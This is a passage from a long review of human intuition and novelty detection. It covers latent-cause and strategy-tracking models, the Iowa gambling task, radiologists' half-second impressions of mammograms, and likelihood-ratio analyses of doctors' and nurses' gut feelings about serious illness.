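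A tendency to assume that things will go on as before makes a new kind of situation harder to detect, because it lowers the probability a person gives to one at the start. If a person in the worked example gives the current kind an 80% chance of continuing, the prior for a new kind falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the first cue raises it to about 17% instead of 50%. Klein and colleagues describe something similar when people defend a frame against facts that don't fit, though people in the microbe task had no story to defend.

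Participants also knew from the instructions that new strains would appear, and "new" was one of the answers on the screen. People rarely have this help outside a laboratory. The experiment therefore shows how people judge newness when asked to, but gives less evidence about whether they would consider it unprompted.

The theory is also used to explain memory. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, propose that a mind updates an old memory when an old cause explains the present well enough, and forms a new memory when no old cause does. *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating* tested the idea on human memory and argues that abrupt changes, which usually bring large prediction errors, prompt people to start a new memory. However, latent-cause models could not explain a result reported in *Memory erasure by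 dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (January 2026), in which a way of extinguishing a learned response erased the original memory.

### Keeping track of a few strategies

Comparing each new case with everything a person has learned would be too much work for a brain from moment to moment. Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, proposed that people instead keep track of only a few strategies at a time, each a set of rules about what to do and what result to expect.

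After each result, the person updates the reliability of each tracked strategy, meaning the probability that it suits the present situation. If one strategy is more likely than not to suit it, the person follows that strategy. If none is, the person assembles a new strategy from pieces of old ones in long-term memory and tries it. They keep the new strategy if it becomes reliable, and drop it if an old one becomes reliable first. In the worked example, the expert with 99 past cases would start a new strategy after the first cue, when their belief that the situation is of the known kind drops just below 50%.

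To test the model, Collins and Koechlin had 22 people look at one of three digits on a screen and press one of four buttons. The right button for a digit brought a reward 90% of the time and the wrong ones 10% of the time, so people couldn't tell much from a single failure. Every 36 to 54 goes, the right buttons changed without warning. In one session each change brought a new set of digit-button pairings, while in the other the same three sets kept coming back.

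Just after the set changed, people chose correctly about 2% of the time because they were still using the old set. About 30 tries later, they were correct 90% of the time. They recovered faster when they had learned the set before. In that case, getting one digit right also made them more likely to get the next one right, even if it was a different digit, which suggests that they were recalling the whole set rather than relearning the pairings one by one.

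Simpler models fitted these results less well. One learned only from rewards, and another could switch between a fixed number of strategies but never create one. A third created a new strategy only when all its existing strategies did worse than pressing buttons at random. This delay made it much slower than people to give up on an old set, unless it tracked just one strategy at a time. With that limit, it could no longer explain how people used early successes to recall old sets.

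The best-fitting model tracks three or four strategies. When 30 other people did the task with four recurring sets instead of three, they performed as if every set were new. In this model, a situation counts as new when none of the few strategies a person is currently tracking will work, so they may treat a situation they have met before as new if they don't have it in mind.

In this experiment and a second one with 49 people, about a third of the participants couldn't recall the three sets afterwards and seemed to relearn them from scratch each time. In the second experiment, this group adjusted more slowly than the others when an old set returned but faster when the set was new, so being quick to treat a situation as new helps only if new situations are common. In the model, the difference between the groups comes from a single setting, how readily a person accepts a strategy they have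 just made up.

All of these people got feedback within seconds, over hundreds of attempts. A fire captain has a few minutes in one house, so he would have to judge reliability from far fewer results, and each would have to be more informative.

### Evidence from the brain

Brain recordings offer some support for all three signals, though they are better at showing when and where the brain responds than what it is computing.

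The clearest evidence for a familiarity signal comes from monkeys. *In search of a recognition memory engram* reports that up to a quarter of the cells recorded in and around the perirhinal cortex respond more strongly to new pictures than to familiar ones. The perirhinal cortex is next to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is central to memory. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that some cells in the human hippocampus and elsewhere in the brain also react to novelty.

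In humans, brain responses to new and familiar items usually begin to differ 150 to 200 milliseconds after the item appears. *Reward Motivation Accelerates the Onset of Neural Novelty Signals in Humans* (Bunzeck, Doeller and colleagues, 2009) found a difference at 85 milliseconds when recognising items could earn a reward. Xu and colleagues recorded brain waves from ten of their maze participants. Activity began to vary with the novelty of a picture at about 200 milliseconds and with surprise at around 300, which supports treating novelty and surprise as separate signals.

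Another wave, called the P3a, peaks about 300 milliseconds after an odd sound or picture and shrinks as the item is repeated. *The Neural Blueprint of Novelty* notes that it doesn't shrink normally in patients with damage to the hippocampus, so the hippocampus may help to register that something has become familiar. But repetition also makes an item less surprising, so we can't tell from the P3a alone whether the novelty signal or the surprise signal is fading.

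Other experiments better separate novelty from broken expectation. *A predictive account of how novelty influences declarative memory* describes one in which people saw four objects in a fixed order and later saw the same objects with the last two swapped. None of the objects was new the second time, but the first two had led people to expect the others in their usual order. The hippocampus responded to the broken expectation. Gross (2006), in *How the Human Brain Detects Unexpected Events*, explains the idea behind such tests, which is that one part of the hippocampus compares predictions from memory with sensory input.

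The hippocampus may also help create new kinds. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged before training didn't fear the tone again when they returned to the first box. Gershman and colleagues reproduced this by setting $a$ to zero at the time of the damage, which forced the model to assign every experience to an existing kind. The same change reproduced the behaviour of rats younger than about 22 days. However, two earlier studies that damaged the area in other ways found that the fear did return, so the result may depend on exactly which tissue is lost.

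Evidence for strategy monitoring comes from scans of the front of the brain. For *Foundations of human reasoning in the prefrontal cortex*, Donoso, Collins and Koechlin (2014) scanned people during a similar task in which the right answers changed without warning. Activity in regions near the midline followed the reliability of the strategy in use. Activity in a second network, which includes the frontal pole (the foremost part of the brain), followed the reliability of two or three alternatives. This agrees well with the limit Collins and Koechlin had estimated from behaviour alone.

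*Neural mechanisms resolving exploitation-exploration dilemmas in the medial prefrontal cortex* (Domenech, Rheims and Koechlin, 2020) reports more precise timings from six epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients did the button task, and the model estimated when each gave up on a set of pairings, usually two to eight goes after a change. Before giving up, they gave the old answer about 85% of the time. On the next go, this fell to about 40% and their responses slowed by a tenth of a second.

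A lower region near the midline tracked how reliable the current strategy was, and updated with each new result about 350 milliseconds after it appeared. On trials that led to a switch, activity in this region changed before the result appeared. Domenech and colleagues interpret this as the brain marking the coming result as one that could end the strategy. From about 250 milliseconds after the result, a higher region stopped showing the signals that normally accompany adjusting a strategy, as if the result counted as a reason to abandon it. The study had six patients and 25 recording points, so the details could easily change in a larger sample.

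Activity in these regions rises and falls with quantities in the models, as we would expect if the brain computes something similar. But other calculations could produce much the same pattern, so the recordings don't show that the brain uses these equations. Gershman and colleagues make no strong claims about how neurons might carry out latent-cause inference.

It is also unclear how well such tasks represent real unfamiliar situations. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* notes that people with damage to the frontal pole often do normally on standard tests but have trouble in real or simulated everyday situations. A button task with three digits is more like those standard tests than like a house fire. The review also links the region to reasoning by analogy and to remembering to carry out intentions later, so tracking alternatives may be only part of what it does.

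## Why the feeling comes before the reasons

The fire captain felt the heat, noticed how quiet the fire was and saw the flames come back, all within a short time. To describe these cues, he would first have had to realise that they mattered, and then go through them one at a time. People can take in many things together when they judge a situation, but they have to explain their judgement piece by piece, so we should expect some delay between a hunch and its reasons. Sometimes people can never give the reasons, because they weren't aware of the cues or because there were too many to list.

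### Many weak cues at once

Isenman (2013) notes in *Understanding Unconscious Intelligence and Intuition* that a person can keep only about four to seven items in mind at a time, whereas each brain cell in a network interacts with many others at once. She illustrates the difference with a small artificial neural network that learned to tell underwater mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. It took in 13 measurements of each echo and passed them through seven intermediate units to two outputs, one for mines and one for rocks. After training, it classified about 94% of new echoes correctly. What it had learned was stored in the strengths of all its connections, so nobody could have read off a short reason for any one answer.

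A calculation shows why a good judgement can come with poor reasons. Suppose an expert draws on 25 independent cues, each of which points to the right answer 60% of the time. If the expert goes with the majority of the cues, the judgement will be right about 85% of the time. Now suppose the expert can name only three of the cues. Someone who went with the majority of those three would be right about 65% of the time, and might reasonably conclude that the expert was overconfident. Real cues overlap, so the benefit of combining them is usually smaller.

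People can also learn patterns that they can't describe. In experiments by the psychologist Arthur Reber, people memorised strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules. They could then pick out new strings that followed the same rules more often than chance, but seemed to have no conscious sense of why those strings fitted. Similarly, an English speaker can hear that "I could not agree to you" is wrong without being able to say why. It is harder to establish whether the people in the experiments really had no idea, because that depends on how the researchers asked them.

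### The limits of self-report

In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson argued against trusting people's explanations of their own choices. In one study they described, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

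Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using a theory about what generally makes people choose things, so an onlooker who shares the theory would give the same explanation. The explanation may be correct, but a person can give it without having observed the cause in their own mind. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can often report what they saw or were thinking about, but doubted their reports of how these things led to a choice.

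The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about what people know but can't say. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that people rely on details while attending to the whole that the details make up. When they recognise a face, they rely on the nose and mouth without attending to either. Polanyi also pointed out that a witness who can't describe a face can often pick the right nose and mouth from a collection of pictures, and the police can combine these into a fair likeness. So how much people can say about what they know depends partly on the help they get.

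### The Iowa gambling task

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues, is perhaps the most influential evidence that people can choose well before they know why. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in two of the decks wins $100, but some also carry a loss. These losses average $1,250 for every ten cards, leaving the player $250 worse off. Every card in the other two decks wins $50, but losses average $250 for every ten cards, leaving the player $250 better off. The players know none of this beforehand.

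The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked players for everything they knew about what was going on and how they felt about it. They also measured the electrical conductivity of players' skin, which rises slightly with sweating and serves as a sign of emotion. On average, players expressed a hunch about which decks were risky at around card 50, and most could explain why by around card 80. But Bechara and colleagues reported that players had begun to favour the better decks, and to sweat slightly more before choosing from the bad ones, while they still said they had no idea which decks were bad.

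Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, didn't show this skin response before choosing. They kept choosing from the bad decks, even after some had worked out which ones were bad. The researchers took all this as support for Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, the idea that bodily reactions learned from past outcomes mark options as good or bad and steer people's choices, sometimes without their awareness.

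Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions had been too vague. When simply asked what they know, people may not mention a suspicion they are still unsure of, or may not think of everything relevant. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the original questions and gave another 20 a more specific questionnaire. It asked them to rate each deck, name the one they would choose if they had to stick with it, and estimate how much each deck won, how often it lost and how large the losses were.

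Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks that had paid that player best up to then. They did so because the $100 decks look better early in the game. One of them pays out nine times before its first loss, of $1,250, so a player who prefers it at card eight is making sensible use of what has happened so far.

The students who answered the old questions behaved much as the original players had. Most students who answered the new questions could already identify one of the best decks when first interrupted, after 20 cards. Throughout the game, their answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their choices did, perhaps because they were still trying out other decks. When students chose well, they could nearly always give estimates of wins and losses that would justify the choice. The only apparent exceptions were one student who seemed to be choosing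 at random and another whose estimates were inaccurate but who could explain what was good or bad about the decks.

This doesn't prove that conscious knowledge guided the choices. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that the students could have based both their answers and their choices on the same knowledge, which they became aware of only when asked. They argue that an unconscious bias isn't needed to explain the results. They add that in the 1997 experiment, players' early preference for good decks, before they had a hunch, was not statistically significant.

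Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their theory is about whether an emotional signal is present, whether or not people are also conscious of the facts. They pointed to the patients who knew which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Maia and McClelland (2005) suggested that these patients might have trouble abandoning a choice that had been good at first. When other researchers shuffled the cards so that the bad $100 decks no longer had an early advantage, such patients did about as well as healthy people.

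Maia and McClelland had not measured skin responses, so a bodily signal could still have come before the knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both skin responses and knowledge in 32 people, half of whom got the specific questions. After about 40 cards, most knew enough to choose well. Until then, their skin responses just before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

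A more recent analysis did find a link between skin responses and choices early in the game, but stronger responses tended to precede risky choices. In *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) reanalysed 4,900 choices by 49 people and compared each skin response with that person's own average. When the response before a card was one standard deviation above average, the odds of choosing a risky deck were 14% higher. The link was clear only in the first 30 or so cards, and the evidence that it weakened later was inconclusive. Players may have felt a warning but not yet heeded it, or they may just have been excited about a bigger prize.

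The original claim that unconscious feelings guide good choices in this game therefore has little support from healthy players. But people can still have a preference they fail to explain when simply asked what they know. The game is also a poor test of judgements like a nurse's. Maia and McClelland point out that conscious reasoning is easier in the game because players can take as long as they like, see the results as numbers and track only four fairly regular decks. People glancing at a medical scan have much less opportunity to reason.

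### Cancer in half a second

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe told the American radio station WBUR (2016) that radiologists sometimes say they know a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is bad as soon as it appears. He and Karla Evans tested this by showing radiologists mammograms for half a second each. Half the images came from women with cancer. The radiologists had to say whether the woman should come back for further examination, and Wolfe put their accuracy at about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. He added that nobody should ever screen for cancer this way.

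In an earlier experiment, Evans and others showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, then asked them to mark where the abnormality was on a blank outline of the breast. The radiologists could tell abnormal scans from normal ones better than chance, but they were no better than chance at marking the place. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, compare this to glancing at a bookshelf, when a person may see that it holds textbooks and not novels without knowing where any particular book is.

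In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed the radiologists the breast opposite the tumour, which had no visible signs of cancer. The radiologists could still tell better than chance which women had the disease, so they weren't just catching a lucky glimpse of the tumour and then forgetting where it was.

Brennan and colleagues extended the test to scans taken before the diagnosis. They showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms, each of one breast, for half a second each, and asked them to rate each scan from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal). There were 40 normal scans and 40 of each kind in the table. The score is the chance that a specialist would rate a randomly chosen scan of that kind as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

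| Scan | Median score | Specialists above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Breast with cancer | 0.81 | 23 of 23 |
| Earlier scan, signs visible in hindsight | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Opposite breast, no cancer | 0.64 | 22 of 23 |
| Earlier scan, no visible signs | 0.56 | 20 of 23 |

The last result is remarkable because the earlier scans show nothing that a radiologist could point to. The effect is also very weak. If a typical specialist saw 100 pairs, each with one of these scans and one normal scan, they would rank about 56 pairs correctly, compared with 50 by guessing. The best specialist would rank 67 correctly. The effect remained after the researchers removed the two scans with the highest average ratings, so it did not depend on one or two odd images. Differences in breast density didn't explain it either.

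These impressions are not very repeatable, so a radiologist who feels sure that a scan is bad may well feel differently about it another day. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same half-second views on two occasions. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, only 13 reached 0.6, which the researchers treat as the minimum for a reliable measure. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31.

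More time doesn't seem to make the signal much clearer. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found no consistent difference between radiologists who had half a second and those who had as long as they liked. The radiologists did better than untrained people, so the impression depends partly on expertise.

Researchers have begun to work out what the radiologists are responding to. One suggestion is that the texture of the whole breast differs slightly in women at higher risk. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, filtered the coarser patterns out of the images, leaving the fine detail. With some filter settings, 34 radiologists got better at picking out scans taken years before a tumour was visible. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first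 impression* reports that computer measurements of the whole image can predict how abnormal a scan will seem at first glance. Such measurements may eventually describe cues that the radiologists can't name.

### Feelings of rightness and of not knowing

A person who can't inspect the grounds for a judgement may still have a feeling about how good it is. Psychologists call such feelings metacognitive because they are about one's own thinking. In experiments published in 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues gave people reasoning problems and asked them to give the first answer that came to mind and rate how right it felt. People could then take as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt less right, they spent longer reconsidering and were more likely to change it. The feeling therefore seems to help people decide whether to think again.

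Answers that came quickly tended to feel more right, but the feeling was a poor guide to whether they were correct. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, and this feels right, so they don't check it. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10. The ball actually costs 5 cents. An answer may come easily because a person has met many similar cases, because the wording suggests it, or because they have heard it recently, and they can't tell which from the feeling of rightness.

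People can also tell very quickly that they don't know something. In 1981, Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey had people memorise sentences stating simple facts about imaginary characters. Some sentences said outright that a fact was unknown, for example that nobody knew whether John had a chair. Later, people were slower to answer "don't know" to questions about these facts than to questions about things the sentences had never mentioned. Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed that people first search memory for anything relevant. If they find nothing, they can say at once that they don't know, but if they find something, they have to check whether it answers the question.

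A fast feeling of not knowing therefore seems to track whether memory contains anything related to the question. The feeling works well for something entirely new, but most unfamiliar situations consist of familiar parts. The operators at Three Mile Island knew the gauges and had many procedures that seemed relevant, so a search of memory would have found a lot of related material. If the same process operates in emergencies, people will get this feeling least often when a situation closely resembles one they understand. They may then have to rely on noticing that their expectations have failed.

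### Turning hunches into cues

The interviews with fire officers and nurses were a form of cognitive task analysis. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, the expert recalls a particular incident, and the researcher, not the expert, infers which cues mattered. The training programme developed from the newborn-unit interviews has spread widely in nursing.

Like Maia and McClelland's questionnaire and the police's collection of noses and mouths, this technique gives people something specific to remember, estimate or recognise instead of leaving them to find their own words. Such methods can uncover knowledge that general questions miss, but they can also suggest answers to people. A nurse who is asked "what was the baby's colour like?" may come to believe that she noticed it at the time, even if she didn't. If other nurses agree on the cue, that shows it is shared knowledge in the profession, but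 we can only tell how well it predicts illness by comparing it with what happened to the babies.

A list of cues may also leave out much of what the expert knows. It might include only the three cues that the expert in the earlier calculation can name, and omit the other 22. It may not show how cues combine either. A checklist for firefighters could include "the room is hot" and "the fire is quiet", but the captain was alarmed because the two occurred together. A trainer can teach that combination once somebody has spotted it, but experts may rely on other combinations that nobody has identified.

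Looking for rules can also get in the way of learning them. In Reber's experiments, people did worse at judging new strings if they knew beforehand that the letters followed a set of rules. Isenman reports similar results from other studies that asked people to search for complex patterns. Similarly, Polanyi observed that a pianist who starts concentrating on their fingers may be unable to go on playing. This is a reason to give trainees plenty of real cases along with the list, so they can also pick up patterns nobody has put into words.

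## When the feeling can be trusted, and when people miss what is new

Seeing many real cases improves a trainee's hunches only if the cases contain patterns worth learning and the trainee finds out how each one ended. Kahneman and Klein state this as two conditions for trusting a hunch. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable connection to what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

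### Valid cues and honest feedback

A building about to collapse in a fire very probably gives some early sign of it, so an experienced commander's sense that a house is dangerous may well have a basis. With share prices, however, traders would already have acted on any public sign that a price was about to rise, and the price would have risen. Long-range political forecasting seems just as hopeless. Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts for about 15 years and found that their long-term ones were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than to the experts, who were well educated and experienced. To illustrate the difficulty, they ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could have known.

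Valid cues don't have to make the outcome certain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they still get better at picking favourable bets.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". His example is an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His hunches came true because he was infecting them. Milder versions are common because people act on their hunches. For example, a doctor who sends every worrying patient to hospital may never learn which of them would have recovered at home.

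### Why confidence doesn't settle it

An answer can feel right and still be wrong, as with the price of the bat and ball. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, whatever its quality, so several weak facts that point the same way can make a person very sure. In their example, Julie is a student about to graduate who could read fluently at the age of four. Most people who hear this immediately think of a grade average about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading predicts university grades only weakly, so the best guess is much closer to the average student's.

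Experts can sense when something is wrong even if they are poor judges of their own hunches. Kahneman and Klein explain that an expert who notices an anomaly is detecting a broken pattern in the outside world, which they may have watched for years. To tell a good hunch from a bad one, experts would have to detect a pattern in their own thinking, and they don't seem to be skilled at that. A nurse can therefore be good at spotting sick babies but poor at judging which of her worries to believe. Kahneman and Klein advise looking at the setting the person works in and their history of learning it, and giving little weight to how certain they sound.

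### Skill in one task and not in the next

In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed which professions develop real expertise. Experienced livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors did well, while stockbrokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some tasks and badly at others. For example, an auditor may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

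Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think that most professionals have it. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Financial analysts may be able to tell whether a company will sell its products, but not whether its shares are too cheap. Kahneman thinks this helps explain overconfidence, because professionals gain confidence from plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, then make long-term judgements on which feedback is slow, sparse and ambiguous. Klein has mostly studied people who seem to know their limits, such as engineers and forecasters. They typically decline questions outside their field and know whom to ask instead. He and Kahneman suggest that clear feedback and personal risk keep such people modest.

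So whether to trust an experienced person depends on what they are judging. A fire captain might be excellent at telling whether a fire is behaving normally but poor at estimating how long an unusual building will stand.

### Practising the normal

An unfamiliar situation seems to rule out skilled intuition, because nobody has had a chance to practise responding to it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding around the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. Any feeling the firefighters have about how long the building will stand comes from experience with buildings whose shielding was intact, so it could be badly wrong.

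People can practise recognising what is normal. A captain who has attended hundreds of house fires has had feedback at each one on how water changes the heat and noise. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) cites studies of patients with chest pain and of children with behavioural problems. These studies suggest that doctors' gut feelings depend above all on knowing what is normal, and much less on knowing the serious disease. This fits the earlier worked example, in which the expert detected a new kind of case because they had narrow and accurate expectations of the old kind.

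A person's sense that "this is wrong" can therefore be reliable even in a situation that is new to everyone, as long as the normal version is regular and the person knows it well. Knowing the normal version doesn't give the same support to their sense of what has gone wrong or what to do about it. The captain whose floor collapsed didn't need to know about the basement fire to decide to leave, because leaving is a good response to many dangers, but he would have needed a correct explanation to put the fire out.

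Kahneman and Klein see recognising an anomaly as a mark of real expertise. They cite descriptions of doctors who realise that a case fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Those descriptions are not measurements, and the claim becomes circular if we call someone a true expert only after they have noticed the anomaly. Kahneman and Klein are themselves guarded, writing that true experts, "it is said", know when they don't know. They are more certain that non-experts, including those who believe they are experts, don't know when they don't know.

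### A hunch as a diagnostic test

One way to find out how good hunches are is to evaluate them like a laboratory test. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people about whom the doctor has the feeling. *Specificity* is the share of people without the illness about whom the doctor doesn't have it. The likelihood ratio combines the two:

$$LR = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}$$

The likelihood ratio measures how many times more common the feeling is with ill patients than with others. Multiplying the odds of illness before the feeling by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 means the feeling provides no evidence of illness.

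Van den Bruel and colleagues used data on 3,890 children with acute illnesses who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctors recorded whether the illness looked serious from the history and examination, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they weren't sure why. The researchers then used hospital records to identify the 21 children who had a serious infection, mostly pneumonia. The doctors had recorded a gut feeling for 13 of these children and for 107 of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 22.

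A harder test is whether a hunch adds anything when the examination is reassuring. Of the 3,369 children with a reassuring examination, six turned out to have a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about two of these six and 44 of the other 3,363, so sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 98.7% and the likelihood ratio was 25.5. The probability of serious infection was about 0.2% among all 3,369 children and about 4% among the 46 who prompted a gut feeling.

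So the hunch raised the estimated risk of a serious infection from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23. This was strong evidence, but there was still about a 96% chance that the child did not have one, because such infections are so rare. If the doctors had acted on every such hunch, they would have caught two more cases and raised 44 false alarms, and they would still have missed the other four cases.

The likelihood ratio is based on only two children. If the doctors hadn't had a hunch about one of them, the ratio would have been about 13. The study's margin of error for the ratio runs from 8 to 82, which corresponds to a probability of between 1% and 13% after a hunch.

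One of the strongest triggers was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones, which raised the odds of a gut feeling 36-fold. A parent knows far better than a doctor what is normal for their child, so the doctor's gut feeling may partly reflect the parent's experience. Diarrhoea made doctors less likely to have a gut feeling, although it can be an early sign of sepsis. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspect that family doctors misjudge this symptom, which would mean their gut feelings are wrong in the same way. Senior doctors had fewer gut feelings than junior ones, perhaps because they had learned to include the same cues in their ordinary assessment, but their gut feelings were no more accurate.

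Other studies of children have been less encouraging. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* reports that in a hospital emergency department, a sense of alarm alone did not significantly predict serious bacterial infection, though a sense of reassurance helped to rule it out. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family* factors in hospital admission reports that alarm was more common with children who had such an infection, so the emergency department study may have been too small to establish a link.

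A much larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, covered 8,394 children with coughs and other respiratory infections. Clinicians who had a gut feeling were more likely to prescribe antibiotics and to refer the child to hospital. But after the researchers allowed for other factors, the feeling was not associated with whether the child needed to come back. Many of the feelings accompanied signs that the clinicians had also recorded, such as crackles in the chest and fast breathing, so a hunch may add little once those signs are taken into account.

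A gut feeling can also serve as one item on a checklist. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that flags a child for possible serious infection if any of four features is present: the doctor's gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, or diarrhoea in a child aged between one and two and a half. Its sensitivity is 97% and its specificity 87%. Among 3,890 children like those in Flanders, such a rule would catch about 20 of the 21 serious infections, compared with 13 for gut feeling alone. It would also flag about 500 children who had no serious infection, compared with 107.

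### Nurses' worry

Many hospitals let nurses call an emergency team when they are worried about a patient, even if the patient's pulse, breathing and other vital signs are normal. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, reviewed 22 articles on what this worry consists of. They found that it depends on knowing the patient, which gives the nurse a baseline for noticing changes. The nurse is again relying on knowledge of what is normal, but for one person. The review doesn't combine the studies to estimate how accurate the worry is overall.

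*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) is one of the largest studies of how accurate nurses' worry is. Nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and whenever it changed. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts. On an average day, 0.15% of patients needed a transfer to intensive care. This rose to 2.6% in the 24 hours after a rating of 3 or 4 (a likelihood ratio of about 18), and to 5.8% after a rating of 4 (about 40).

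Reviewers who didn't know the ratings looked at 492 cases in which a nurse had suspected that a patient was deteriorating, and agreed with the nurse in 77% of them. They agreed less often with nurses in their first year (68%) than with more experienced nurses (79%).

The nurses also knew the patients' vital signs, so these ratings were not pure hunches. Their worry may also have helped bring about the outcome it predicted, as in the typhoid story but to a milder degree. When their worry rose to 2 or more, nurses called a doctor or other senior clinician over 90% of the time, and some of those calls may have led to transfers that would not otherwise have happened.

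*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) compared that scale with a standard warning score on 313 patients in a Belgian hospital. The nurses' scale covers nine signs, such as a staring gaze, a change in skin colour or unusual restlessness, while the standard score uses vital signs. Ten patients died, needed an urgent resuscitation call or went to intensive care unexpectedly within a day. The nurses' scale flagged nine of them and the standard score flagged three, but the nurses' scale also raised 22 false alarms, compared with eight for the standard score.

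The likelihood ratios were about 12 for the nurses' scale and 11 for the standard score, so an alarm from either was about equally strong evidence, but the nurses missed far fewer patients. With only ten events, this comparison could easily change. Also, a nurse who ticks "staring gaze" on a form is no longer relying on an unexplained feeling.

A nurse's worry also seems to justify a visit from the rapid response team when the patient's vital signs are not abnormal. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) found that, at a São Paulo hospital, 40% of patients went to intensive care after a call based on worry alone, compared with 50% after a call based on vital signs. The nurses may have caught problems earlier, when they were easier to treat, or they may have called about milder cases. Staff concern is also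 useful in software. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that adding hospital staff's messages to a computer's risk score improved its predictions.

### Doctors' suspicions of cancer

Family doctors' feelings about cancer are weaker evidence. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, combined four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times higher when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling. The studies differed a good deal. Without the one outlier, which covered patients already referred for investigation, the odds were about five times higher.

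This figure is an odds ratio, which compares patients who prompted the feeling with patients who didn't, so it overstates how far the feeling should move a doctor's estimate. In the Norwegian study in the review, 82 of 5,369 patients (1.5%) had cancer. Among the 1,515 patients the doctor had a suspicion about, 3.8% had it. The odds ratio is over 6, but the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the suspicion should change the odds of cancer, is only about 2.6.

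The doctors in that study also investigated 90% of the patients they had a feeling about and 31% of the others, so they had more chance of finding cancer where they suspected it. In a Dutch study, when doctors with over 15 years' experience referred patients on a gut feeling, 43% of those patients were diagnosed with cancer within three months. The figure for less experienced doctors was 26%. The difference may reflect better judgement, or older doctors may have older patients.

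In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022) asked 155 Spanish family doctors about such feelings towards 1,487 adult patients. The doctors felt a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations, while the Flemish doctors had a gut feeling about 3% of children. The Spanish doctors caught 59% of serious illness and the Flemish doctors 62%, but the Spanish doctors raised many more false alarms.

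| Judgement and outcome | Chance before the hunch | Likelihood ratio | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish doctors, serious infection, all children | 0.5% | 22 | 11% |
| Flemish doctors, serious infection, reassuring examination | 0.2% | 25.5 | 4% |
| Mayo Clinic nurses, worry of 3 or 4, intensive care within a day | 0.15% | 18 | 2.6% |
| Belgian nurses' scale, death or emergency within a day | 3.2% | 12 | 29% |
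| Spanish doctors, serious disease within two months | 4.6% | 2.8 | 12% |
| Norwegian doctors, cancer | 1.5% | 2.6 | 4% |

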